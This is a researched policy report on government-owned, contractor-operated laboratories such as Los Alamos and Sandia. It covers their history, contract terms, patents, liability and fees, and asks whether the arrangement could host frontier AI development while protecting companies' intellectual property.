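# Government-owned, contractor-operated facilities for frontier AI development and the protection of intellectual property

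## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory?

A government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, or GOCO, is a research site that the government owns and an outside organisation runs under contract. The United States devised the arrangement while building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and still uses it for most of its nuclear weapons research and for many of its largest particle accelerators and supercomputers. Some people now propose it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under these proposals, a company would develop its models at a government site, with government computers and security, and would keep its intellectual property.

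Whether an AI company could do this, and who would then own and control what, depends on the kind of site, who employs the people there and what the contract allows. A government that owned the computers would not necessarily own the models trained on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does much of its training on computers rented from Amazon and Google, and neither of them owns Claude as a result. A government could rent out computers in the same way, but governments usually want more than rent, and American law attaches conditions when public money pays for research.

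### Three forms of ownership

The simplest case is a laboratory that the government both owns and runs. The US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels and carbon capture, is one example, with sites in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon. Anderson, then its director, explains in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* that it is the only one of the department's seventeen national laboratories of this type.

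At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the property and a contractor runs it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* describes the original arrangement, made for what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the University of California provided the employees and managers. A physicist at Los Alamos today therefore works for a contractor in a building owned by the Energy Department, mostly on problems the department sets.

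A fully private laboratory has no such division. Google trains its Gemini models with its own employees in data centres it owns, and it decides, within the law, what to build and when to release it.

For AI, the most important difference between these forms may be who employs the staff. Gallo (2026) notes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a review for Congress, that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a new public research centre, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that covers nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. A contractor can try to match these salaries, though someone still has to fund them. But one person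 at the laboratories, Anderson, presents direct federal operation as an advantage in working with private firms.

### Operators, research centres and users

The operating contractor, the organisation that holds the contract, can be a single institution. Stanford University runs SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, and the industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia, a weapons engineering laboratory, through a subsidiary. Often the contractor is a consortium, a group of organisations that bid together and usually form a new company to hold the contract. For example, Triad National Security, which won the Los Alamos contract in 2018, is made up of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation that also runs or helps to run at least five other national laboratories.

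Operators are usually sorted into universities, nonprofits and industry, but these categories are rough. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Total and federally financed R&D expenditures* lists Los Alamos under industry, although the members of its operator, Triad, are two public university systems and a nonprofit. None of the operators on Gallo's list develops frontier AI.

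Because the government owns the site, it can change the operator and keep the laboratory. Western Electric, a maker of telephone equipment, first owned the company that operated Sandia. Lockheed Martin owned it from 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over as operator in 2017. This arrangement might make an AI company uncomfortable, because if it ran a GOCO and lost the contract, the buildings, the computers and probably much of the staff would stay behind. Whether its models also stayed would depend on the intellectual property terms.

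Sixteen of the seventeen national laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. The term is easy to confuse with GOCO, but it describes a relationship with a government agency. An FFRDC exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. According to Gallo, twelve agencies sponsored 41 of them in February 2026, and two features mark them out:

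- An FFRDC may see government and supplier data, including other firms' proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not.
- The tie lasts. An agency signs for up to five years at a time and can renew after a review, and Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State under the same contract since 1964.

In return, the centre must act in the public interest and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, meaning outside business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. That ban does not cover the centre's parent organisation, so in principle an AI company could set up a separate subsidiary to run an FFRDC and keep bidding for federal research work itself. The conflict-of-interest rule looks like the harder obstacle, because the company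 would have a commercial stake in the field its subsidiary was advising the government on.

An institution can be a GOCO, an FFRDC, or both. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, is run by a contractor but is not one of the 41 FFRDCs. Project Air Force, which the RAND Corporation has run since 1946, is an FFRDC, but it produces policy studies and does not operate a government laboratory. The type of contract is a separate distinction. Los Alamos and its sister laboratories work under management and operating contracts, which only the Energy Department may use, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

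Outside researchers and companies can work at a GOCO without being its operating contractor. Many of the laboratories contain user facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outsiders may use under standard terms. The users can far outnumber the staff. Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025), a set of profiles of all seventeen laboratories, lists about 3,800 staff and 16,350 facility users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California in fiscal year 2023. GE Aerospace, for example, has simulated a new aircraft engine design on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. This partly answers the opening question, since it shows that a private firm can do its own engineering on a government computer without joining the laboratory or helping to run it.

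### The size of the Energy Department's system

Contractors run sixteen of the seventeen laboratories. The department's Office of Science oversees ten of the sixteen, according to *DOE Project Streamlining*, a July 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a separately organised weapons agency within the department, oversees three, and three other offices oversee one each. Together the sixteen spent about $21 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, roughly two-thirds of what all FFRDCs spent.

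The profiles in Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* add up to about 75,000 full-time-equivalent staff and $24 billion in operating costs for all seventeen laboratories in fiscal year 2023. The laboratories vary so much in size that the average means little. Ames, in Iowa, had 306 staff and cost $64 million, while Sandia had more than 14,000 and cost $4.6 billion. Some of the money comes from outside the Energy Department. More than a quarter of Sandia's costs went on work for other agencies and outside customers.

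The totals are also approximate, because the laboratories count staff differently and the numbers have since changed. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* lists 16,487 employees in fiscal year 2025, well above the 11,591 full-time equivalents of two years earlier, though headcounts are higher than counts of full-time equivalents. Marshall (2025), in *DOE labs eye 3,000 job cuts over Trump funding rollbacks*, reported that laboratory officials were considering more than 3,000 layoffs, over a third of them at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. For scale, Congress gave the whole department $49.1 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief*.

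There are also exceptions to "government-owned." Stanford owns the land under SLAC and leases it to the government, and the University of California does the same at Berkeley. At Pacific Northwest, Battelle owns 187 acres next to the government's 594. The Department of Energy counts long-term, rent-free leases among the benefits some contractors bring. The government therefore already has public laboratories on land that others own, and a company that put its own building on public land would reverse this arrangement.

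### What an AI company would be protecting

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The core of such a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, which accounts for much of the cost of developing it.

The law protects this kind of property in several ways. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, normally for twenty years from filing, in exchange for a public description of how it works. Copyright protects the particular form of a text, picture or computer program against copying, but not the underlying ideas. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret protection has no fixed term, but it ends if the information becomes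 public.

AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy to protect their weights and training methods, so a shared site is riskier for them than for a firm whose main asset is a patent. The patent holder has already published the invention and can sue anyone who copies it. An AI company whose weights leak may be able to sue the person who took them, but it cannot make them secret again.

### Four levels of hosting

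"Hosting" here means providing a government site, computer or secure environment for AI work, whoever owns the result. The term covers very different arrangements, and people proposing one often rely on the credibility of another. The arrangements fall into four levels, ordered roughly by how closely the company's work is entangled with the government's.

1. **Running a finished private model on a government computer.** The company trains the model elsewhere and installs a copy of the weights on a laboratory's machine, where the laboratory's staff use it. The company risks that copy, but its training methods and its next model stay at home.
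2. **A private data centre on government land.** The company owns the computers, and the government acts mainly as landlord. Some laboratories have a great deal of room: Idaho National Laboratory covers about 569,000 acres and has 336 buildings in use or on standby. Government staff need not see anything inside the data centre unless the lease gives them the right to.
3. **Joint research on shared machines.** Company and laboratory researchers work on the same problem with the laboratory's equipment. Los Alamos has done this since 2023 with Mercury Bio, a small drug-delivery company in Santa Fe, using its supercomputers and AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. The American Science Cloud, a shared computing platform within the department's Genesis Mission for AI in science, extends the idea to many partners at once. Its first funding round gave access to 342 organisations, private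 companies among them, according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. Since both sides contribute ideas, they have to agree beforehand on who owns what comes out.
4. **Full development of a frontier model inside the facility.** The company's researchers, training data, unpublished methods and half-trained weights would all be on the site, probably for months, and the computers would belong to the government. Oak Ridge researchers have used Frontier to develop software for training a language model with a trillion weights, which is technically a relative of this. But that was a public laboratory's own project, meant to help science, and it did not have to guard a company's commercial secrets.

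Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the others. A company that leases land for a data centre learns something about permits and power supply, but very little about whether its researchers could work in the same building as a rival's. For full development, the AI company would also have to choose between becoming the operating contractor and being a guest in a laboratory run by another organisation, a choice the lower levels mostly avoid. As operator, it would take on public duties but have more say over the site and its security. As a guest, it would be freer to leave but would have to trust the other organisation's staff with its secrets.

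All four levels differ from nationalisation, in which the state takes over the company, including the models it has already built and the power to appoint its managers. A hosted company keeps its owners and its other business. Beyond the laws that apply to the company anywhere, the government has only the powers over the hosted work that the company agreed to in a lease or contract. But the government would have a good deal of control over the company without owning any of it if the only computers large enough for its next model were on a government site and the government could decline to renew the agreement.

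## How did public science come to be run by contractors?

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, it had plenty of money but very few people who could design a bomb or make the material for one. The physicists worked for universities, and the engineers who could build large chemical plants worked for companies. Hiring whole organisations was quicker than recruiting their employees one at a time, and the government had done it before. In the First World War it hired DuPont, a chemical company specialising in explosives, to build and operate five explosives plants, one of them with a town for 30,000 workers, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history. In 1943 the Army applied much the same arrangement to a research laboratory.

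### Three contractors for the atomic bomb

The Army first planned for the scientists designing the bomb at Los Alamos to serve as commissioned officers. But some of the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, most wanted to recruit refused to work under military command, so the Army needed a civilian employer for them. It chose the University of California, where Oppenheimer taught and the physicist Ernest Lawrence was already working on uranium for the project.

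The University of California's leaders agreed to run Los Alamos without knowing what the laboratory was for. Even Robert Underhill, who signed the first contract, did not find out until months later, according to Fox News' *U. of California Re-Awarded Los Alamos Labs Contract*. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), a history of the university's weapons laboratories, recounts that the university's president, Robert Sproul, once speculated in public that the laboratory might be devising a death ray. The university received a modest fixed payment for its costs in running the laboratory and regarded the work as a public service that would end with the war.

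DuPont was harder to persuade. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted the company to produce plutonium, a bomb material made in nuclear reactors, though nobody had yet operated one. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research for a week and concluded that regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, the company's president, Walter Carpenter, also feared an accident that could devastate the surrounding area. Critics had already called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. Groves appealed to the directors' patriotism, and the company accepted on 1 December 1942, one day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

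DuPont went on to build and run the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. The terms it obtained went well beyond payment:

- **Fee.** The government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, which the contract included for purely legal reasons. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves recalls that the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Its auditors then asked for 33 cents back, because the contract had not yet run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck*, a news report on DuPont's next atomic contract, gives a different story, in which the company waited until 1950 for its dollar.
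- **Liability.** The government took responsibility for any harm the work caused. No insurer could have covered it: the project was secret, and nobody could estimate how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do or when radiation injuries would appear. A special fund under DuPont's control paid smaller claims once the government had approved them. At the company's request, President Roosevelt initialled a letter setting out the arrangement.
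- **Patents.** Any patent rights from the work went to the government. DuPont had asked to receive none.
- **Control.** DuPont insisted on complete control of design, construction and operation, with the Chicago physicists in a subordinate role. Groves welcomed this because it spared him from coordinating a university and a company.

DuPont did not want control at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it built a smaller pilot plant on similar financial terms. It would not vouch for the design, so the Chicago scientists had to approve every feature.

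Union Carbide, another chemical company, operated a much larger plant, K-25, at Oak Ridge through a subsidiary. K-25 cost roughly half a billion dollars and separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. M. W. Kellogg, an engineering firm, had set up a separate company, Kellex, to design the plant. Percival Keith, who led Kellex, recalled in an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Groves favoured DuPont as the operator. Keith recommended Carbide instead, partly out of respect for one of its executives. Carbide took a conventional fixed fee on top of its costs.

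The three contractors made different choices after the war. DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement within weeks of Japan's surrender and left Hanford in 1946, despite a plea from the Secretary of War. General Electric took over. In 1950 the government asked DuPont back to build the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which would make material for hydrogen bombs. The company agreed, again for a fee of one dollar, on condition that it had full responsibility and that President Truman confirmed in writing how important the project was. It stayed until 1989. Carbide remained at Oak Ridge until 1984. Sproul wanted the university to give up Los Alamos, but Lawrence persuaded him and the governing board to keep it.

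### Patents as a means of control

In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to secure as much control of the bomb project as possible through patents. Under the government's standard research contract at the time, a contractor could patent what it invented and keep the title, while the government received only a licence for defence purposes. Officials then began renegotiating these contracts so that the government decided who owned each invention.

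The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, then adapted the terms to the work, according to its official history (Manhattan District, 1946). It distinguished rights to an invention inside the atomic field, which the government wanted to control, from rights to use the same invention elsewhere.

| Work under the contract | Rights the contractor was sure to keep |
|---|---|
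| Supplying standard products | All its patent rights |
| Production with some development | At least the sole licence outside the atomic field |
| Production with substantial research | At least a non-exclusive licence outside the atomic field |
| Basic research | None, though officials could grant some |

A contractor that needed more of the government's secret knowledge could count on keeping fewer rights to its inventions. It could still keep more than the minimum if an invention grew out of expertise its employees already had.

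In three contracts, General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project, but it later accepted the standard terms. DuPont took the opposite position at Hanford and refused even to report inventions. It could do this because Carpenter had ruled out staying in the atomic weapons business. By the end of 1946, the project's patent staff had recorded 5,600 inventions and were administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts. An AI company would probably negotiate like General Electric, because it would expect to sell products based on what it learned.

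### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

After the war, Congress wanted civilians in control of atomic energy and did not want private firms to own the means of making bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Army's plants and laboratories to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission now owned all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could produce it in significant quantities. A private company could still mine uranium ore, but needed a licence to sell it. Information about weapons, fissionable material and atomic power was secret by default, even if a private researcher had produced it.

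The act also restricted private patents in three ways:

- Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. Congress cancelled existing patents of this kind and promised compensation.
- The owner of any other patent could not use it to stop atomic research.
- For peaceful uses of atomic energy, the commission could declare a patent important to the public interest and license it to others, who would pay the owner a royalty.

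The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 explicitly allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to have contractors, rather than its own employees, produce fissionable material in government-owned facilities, so the wartime arrangement continued in peacetime.

By the early 1950s, electricity from nuclear reactors looked feasible, and the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to help pay for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under a government licence and gave them access to some of the secret information they needed. It also allowed ordinary patents on civilian nuclear inventions, though for the first few years the commission could make owners of important patents license them to competitors.

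Congress kept many rights for the government. Weapons inventions remained unpatentable, and the government normally owned its contractors' nuclear inventions. Companies could not own the fuel in their own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1964. Like DuPont before them, they also had trouble finding insurance for a catastrophe nobody could price. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability and had the government cover damage beyond what private insurers would.

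State ownership came before private industry in atomic energy, but would come after it in AI. Under a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government would have to take models, computers and patents from the companies that own them, and probably compensate those companies. Hosting by contract avoids this, but only if the companies agree to the terms.

### AT&T at Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as the engineering division of Los Alamos and soon moved to Albuquerque. It turned the physicists' designs into weapons that factories could build in quantity, and the University of California did not want to manage work so close to manufacturing. In May 1949 Truman asked AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, to take over. AT&T owned both Bell Laboratories, perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the country, and Western Electric, which manufactured its equipment. It was used to taking devices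 from research to mass production.

AT&T set up Sandia Corporation under Western Electric and ran the laboratory without profit or fee for more than forty years. But it stood to gain in other ways from the government's goodwill. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with the two companies still together, after the Defense Department argued that a break-up would harm military work.

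AT&T gave up the Sandia contract in 1993, nine years after a later antitrust case broke up its telephone monopoly. Martin Marietta took over and soon became part of Lockheed Martin. Sandia Corporation remained the operating company under its new owners until 2017, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

### Nine universities at Brookhaven

After the Second World War, physicists in the north-eastern United States had no large reactor or accelerator nearby, and no university there could afford to build one alone. In 1946 nine universities, including Columbia, Harvard, MIT and Princeton, formed a nonprofit company, Associated Universities, to run a laboratory for the region. The government supplied the money and a former army camp on Long Island, where Brookhaven National Laboratory opened in 1947.

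The joint company let universities that competed for scientists and prestige share machines that none of them controlled alone. Sharing was fairly easy for them because academic physicists wanted to publish their results anyway. AI companies would want to share the machines but keep their results to themselves.

Associated Universities lost the laboratory after fifty years. In 1997 the Energy Department learned that radioactive tritium had been leaking for years from a reactor's storage pool into the groundwater. Local residents were furious, and the Energy Secretary ended the contract. A new company formed by Stony Brook University and Battelle took over in 1998. Most of the staff, the buildings and the machines stayed.

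### Caltech at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds planetary spacecraft for NASA, began in 1936, when graduate students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) started testing rocket motors in a dry riverbed near Pasadena. The head of the Army Air Corps saw their work and wanted rockets to help aircraft take off from short runways. This led to a $1,000 grant in January 1939, according to Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (2007). Larger Army contracts followed, and the government acquired a laboratory that Caltech was already running.

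When the Army transferred JPL to NASA in 1958, NASA kept Caltech as the operator. This gave the laboratory close ties to academic scientists and a good deal of independence. But Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, later complained that Caltech initially did little for a substantial fee.

In its ninety years at JPL, Caltech has never had to compete for the contract to run the laboratory. In May 2026 NASA announced that it would open the next contract to other bidders. The current one runs until September 2028 and is worth up to $30 billion. NASA (2026) says that the growth of the space industry may have created a market for running the laboratory, and that JPL will stay where it is whoever wins. Texas A&M University has already submitted a bid, according to The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90*.

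### Joint companies at Los Alamos and Livermore

The government created a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, during the Korean War. Officials wanted it to compete with Los Alamos for the best people and designs. The University of California operated both laboratories as a contractor.

For decades the university treated the two laboratories as a public service and mostly left them alone. In 1970 a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord." When the Energy Department considered opening the contracts to competition in 1992, the university's president said it would not bid, and the department renewed them without competition. But the new contracts tied a larger fee to measured performance, which made the university more like an ordinary contractor.

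The University of California's position weakened after a 1999 espionage investigation and a series of security lapses at Los Alamos. A purchasing scandal followed in 2002. Auditors checked 170,000 transactions and found only $3,000 of fraud and $320,000 of questionable costs in a purchasing budget of $120 million. The political damage was much greater, partly because the laboratory had fired two employees who had been in touch with the Department of Energy about irregularities. In 2003 the department decided to put the Los Alamos contract out to bid, although its own review had found that the science was unaffected.

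The department also required bidders for either weapons laboratory to bring a partner to run the business side, and it raised the fee to attract private firms. These changes suited large engineering companies, which had experience with nuclear sites, construction and safety rules. They were awkward for the university. One of its officials had written in 1991, "One does not compete to perform a public service." In a 2004 poll, its faculty backed continued management of the laboratories by three to one, but only about a quarter supported sharing the job with an industrial partner.

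The university bid anyway, together with the engineering companies Bechtel, Washington Group International and BWX Technologies. The Daily Bruin (2006), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, reported that their joint company, Los Alamos National Security, beat a partnership of the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin. UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins* reports that Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman stressed that the new contract was not a continuation of the old one. When the joint company took over in June 2006, the laboratory's staff became its employees instead of the university's. A similar company, with Battelle as an additional member, took over Livermore in October 2007.

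Under the new model, an operator could still lose its contract. Los Alamos National Security lost its contract after a run of safety problems, and Triad replaced it in November 2018. The University of California was a member of both companies, so it continued to help run the laboratory after its industrial partners left.

### Which of the founding conditions hold for AI?

The wartime contractors could easily accept government ownership because only the government could buy plutonium or an atomic bomb. DuPont therefore gave up little by handing over its patents. But AI companies sell to businesses, governments and the public, so a model developed at a government site would be worth much less to its developer if only the government could use it.

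There was also no commercial nuclear industry in 1943, and DuPont did not intend to start one. General Electric was more interested in other uses of its inventions and bargained harder over them. Once nuclear power looked commercially promising, Congress gave private companies much more freedom. Frontier AI already has a large market, so companies have a reason to resist terms that DuPont requested.

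Secrecy at atomic weapons plants is only a partial precedent for frontier AI. Both involve information that foreign governments would like to steal. But most of the secrets at Hanford belonged to the US government, and DuPont risked few of its own by working there. An AI company would bring secrets that it needs to keep from other companies, possibly including ones at the same site, and perhaps from the government.

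During the war and much of the Cold War, the government could pay for facilities that no company would have built on its own. The biggest change since then is that the largest technology companies can now outspend the Energy Department. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $90 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, nearly twice the department's whole budget for 2026. The government would therefore need to offer these companies something besides money, such as electricity, land, better security or protection from liability. A smaller AI company that cannot afford its own data centres might still want to use the government's computers.

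## How does the operating contract divide control, and how well has it worked?

The wartime agreements with DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California developed into a standard form, the management and operating contract. In principle, the government decides what the laboratory should work on, and the contractor decides how to do the work. Official reviews since the 1990s have mostly found good science, but they have also found that federal officials interfere too much in how the contractor does the work.

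According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), a site run under this kind of contract must be wholly or principally devoted to the agency's own major programmes, and the work must be at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business. An AI company that ran the site and trained its next commercial model there would probably fail both tests. It could instead run a laboratory that did AI research for the government, or train its own model as a guest at a laboratory that someone else ran.

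### From the mission to the renewal

The head of the agency must personally decide that a site needs a management and operating contract. Congress funds almost all of these sites through their own lines in the Energy Department's budget, and the department assigns the work. The contractor may not work for anyone else at the site unless the contract allows it, and its employees may not supervise federal staff or decide basic government policy.

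The department then invites bids. The winner usually has to form a new company that does nothing but run the site, with its parent organisations guaranteeing its performance. The Department of Energy says it wants a separate company because it has to share sensitive information with the contractor and keep the parents' other business from influencing the work.

Bidding is slow and expensive. The last competition for Los Alamos drew four bids, according to HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 89233218CNA000001*, a copy of the federal contract record. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, reported in 2018 that the University of Texas System had approved about $4.5 million to prepare its losing bid. Members of Congress and companies have complained that some of the department's competitions drag on and that it has abruptly cancelled awards worth billions, according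 to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*. NASA announced the competition for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory more than two years before the current contract ends. If a competition for an AI facility took that long, the computers a company had planned to use might be out of date before it took over.

Once the contractor is in place, the government pays its costs. The contractor writes cheques on a special bank account, and the Treasury covers them overnight, so the contractor needs very little money of its own. In exchange, it has to keep its site accounts by the department's rules and link them to the department's own, and the department's inspector general can audit them.

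Every year officials grade the contractor against goals they set beforehand, and the grade determines part of its fee. Good grades can also extend the contract. Triad, the current operator of Los Alamos, won a five-year contract in 2018, with up to five one-year extensions depending on its performance, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018).

Some contracts tie their length more tightly to performance. One model clause from the Department of Energy gives a contractor two extra years once it has earned the top rating twice in a row, and takes a year away for a rating of "Good". The contract can last up to twenty years, but in return the contractor accepts a fee that is usually 5 to 15% smaller. An AI company could not safely plan on having the site for twenty years, because the government can end the contract early for its own convenience and the extra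 years lapse if Congress stops funding the work.

### Who employs the staff, owns the equipment and pays for accidents

The contractor hires, pays and manages the laboratory's employees. The Energy Department has roughly 14,000 employees, while its management and operating contractors have about 100,000. Most of the workforce stays when the operator changes, so the department takes a close interest in pensions and reviews executive pay.

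A contractor can pay its staff more than the government will reimburse, but it must cover the difference itself. In their 2025–26 budget, the University of California Regents set aside about $3.3 million from the university's share of the fees for compensation at Los Alamos and Livermore that the government does not cover. An AI company that brought in a few dozen of its own researchers at their usual salaries could easily spend its entire fee this way.

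The government owns the equipment that the contractor buys with contract money, just as it owns the buildings. If an AI company ran the site and bought thousands of chips with that money, the government would own them from the start.

The government also bears most of the liability. It normally reimburses the contractor for claims by outsiders unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. Around 1990, after complaints that contractors never paid for their mistakes, the department issued a rule making them liable for some negligence. It later weakened the rule and adopted a clause that lets it withhold some or all of the fee after a serious failure. The usual penalty for a bad accident is therefore the loss of the fee and perhaps of the contract.

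The Price-Anderson Act sets separate rules for nuclear accidents and protects the Energy Department's contractors as well as private reactor owners. If an accident at a laboratory exposes the public to radiation, the government pays the claims against the contractor and its suppliers, up to a legal limit. In 2024 Congress extended this protection to 2065.

Price-Anderson would be of little use to an AI company because it covers only nuclear incidents. It would not apply, for example, if a model developed at a national laboratory helped someone attack a power grid. A closer precedent is Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that allows some agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in defence work. A company in DuPont's position, facing a harm that no insurer can price, might well ask for such an indemnity. It would be harder to justify for a model that the company also sold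 to the public, since taxpayers would then be insuring a commercial product.

### Conflicts of interest

An AI company would find it hard to satisfy the rule against organisational conflicts of interest. If OpenAI ran a laboratory that tested AI models for the Energy Department, it would be judging its rivals' products. It might also advise on safety standards that its own models had to meet, and its employees could see information that Google or Anthropic had given the government in confidence.

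The main safeguard is the separate company. Operators can also keep certain employees off certain projects, limit who sees which files, or have the parent stay out of contracts that the laboratory helped design. The regulations in the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts* (2000) also cover individual employees, with sections on gifts and the use of privileged information.

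These safeguards are easier to apply to the existing operators than to an AI company. Universities sell little that competes with a laboratory's work. Honeywell, which runs Sandia, makes aircraft parts and building controls, but it has no commercial market in nuclear weapons. An AI company's main business would be in the laboratory's own field. Strict separation would also defeat much of the purpose of hiring the company, because the researchers whose experience the government wanted would have to stay out of the laboratory.

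### What the operators of Los Alamos have earned

To set the largest fee a contractor could earn, the department takes the expected cost of the work, looks up the maximum fee for that cost in a published schedule, and adjusts it for eight factors in the regulations. For a laboratory, it must first decide whether any fee is appropriate, since a nonprofit university may be willing to work without one. If so, the fee is normally limited to 75% of what the same formula would give at a site that is not a laboratory, such as a weapons plant.

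At Los Alamos, roughly half the fee is fixed and the other half depends on the annual evaluation. Robbins (2024), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, published the calculation for Triad on behalf of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons agency within the Energy Department:

| Goal | Fee at stake | Score | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $11,138,300 | 94% | $10,470,002 |
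| Global nuclear security | $2,784,575 | 92% | $2,561,809 |
| Science and technology | $2,784,575 | 100% | $2,784,575 |
| Operations and infrastructure | $6,961,438 | 83% | $5,777,994 |
| Leadership | $4,176,863 | 90% | $3,759,177 |
| Total | $27,845,751 | 91% | $25,353,557 |

Triad also received a fixed fee of $25,078,703, including about $3.2 million for work for other agencies and outside customers. This brought its total fee to $50,432,260 out of a possible $52,924,454. The lost points reduced its fee by about $2.5 million, less than 5% of the maximum.

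The contract could be worth about $48.3 billion over ten years and four months, according to HigherGov, or roughly $4.7 billion a year. Triad's fee, which its members share, is therefore a little over 1% of the money it manages. The rate was similar for outside work at Sandia in fiscal year 2025, for which the Department of Energy's *Modification 0229* (2024) set a fixed fee of $13.05 million on estimated costs of $1.45 billion, or 0.9%.

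Earlier operators of Los Alamos earned very different fees. The University of California received under $10 million a year when it ran the laboratory alone, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Its successor from 2006, Los Alamos National Security, could expect about $60 million. In fiscal year 2011 it received $76.1 million and a one-year contract extension, according to ExchangeMonitor's *FY2011 FEE DETAILS FOR LANL, SANDIA* (2014). For the 2018 competition, NNSA first proposed a maximum of $30 million a year, then raised it to $50 million after industry objected.

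A $50 million fee is attractive to an engineering company or a university because the government supplies nearly all the capital. It would matter much less to a large AI company such as Alphabet, whose capital spending in 2025 averaged about $50 million every five hours. A bigger drawback for an AI company would be that the contract takes up the time of its best researchers, who could otherwise be working on products worth far more than the fee. The company would need another reason to take the contract, such as access to computers or influence over government policy, and either would worsen its conflicts of interest.

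A small fee would also give the government little influence over the company. Triad could have lost at most about $28 million through poor grades in 2024, an amount that would matter little to a large AI company. The government would have more influence if it controlled access to computers or electricity that the company could not get elsewhere.

### Do the grades mean much?

The annual grades vary little. NNSA evaluated eight major contracts for fiscal year 2025, and six contractors earned between 91 and 92% of their award fees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. Triad earned 89%. Grades depend partly on officials' judgement and partly on specific milestones, and contractors can do worse on the milestones. The contractor at Savannah River in South Carolina was rated "Very Good" overall but received only about $13 million of a possible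 $32 million for meeting its milestones.

One explanation is that most of the contractors perform well. Another is that a single grade averages very different kinds of success and failure. In fiscal year 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad delivered a plutonium bomb core almost three months early and restored a plutonium recycling process that Los Alamos had lost in 2013. But it carried out only five of ten planned tests at a major explosives facility, and its construction projects ran late and over budget. An overall grade of 89% could describe that year, but so could a grade ten points higher or lower.

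NNSA has occasionally used the fee to punish an operator severely. In 2014 a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, and the repository closed for almost three years. The agency cut the operator's fee for 2014 by about 90%.

Some scientists worry about the opposite problem, that managers will pursue the fee at the expense of research. A National Research Council committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, spoke to dozens of scientists and engineers, and repeatedly asked for specific examples of this, but received none. At most about a tenth of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering. Senior NNSA officials told the committee that the award fee was not a significant motivator for the laboratories. If they were right, the fee did little harm to research, but the government was also paying for an incentive that had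 little effect.

Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), a commission that reviewed all the laboratories for Congress, recommended replacing award fees with a fixed fee at competitive rates. They also proposed more independence for laboratories that perform well and closer supervision for those that do not. Ten years later, the Department of Energy still describes a contract with an award fee as generally the right type.

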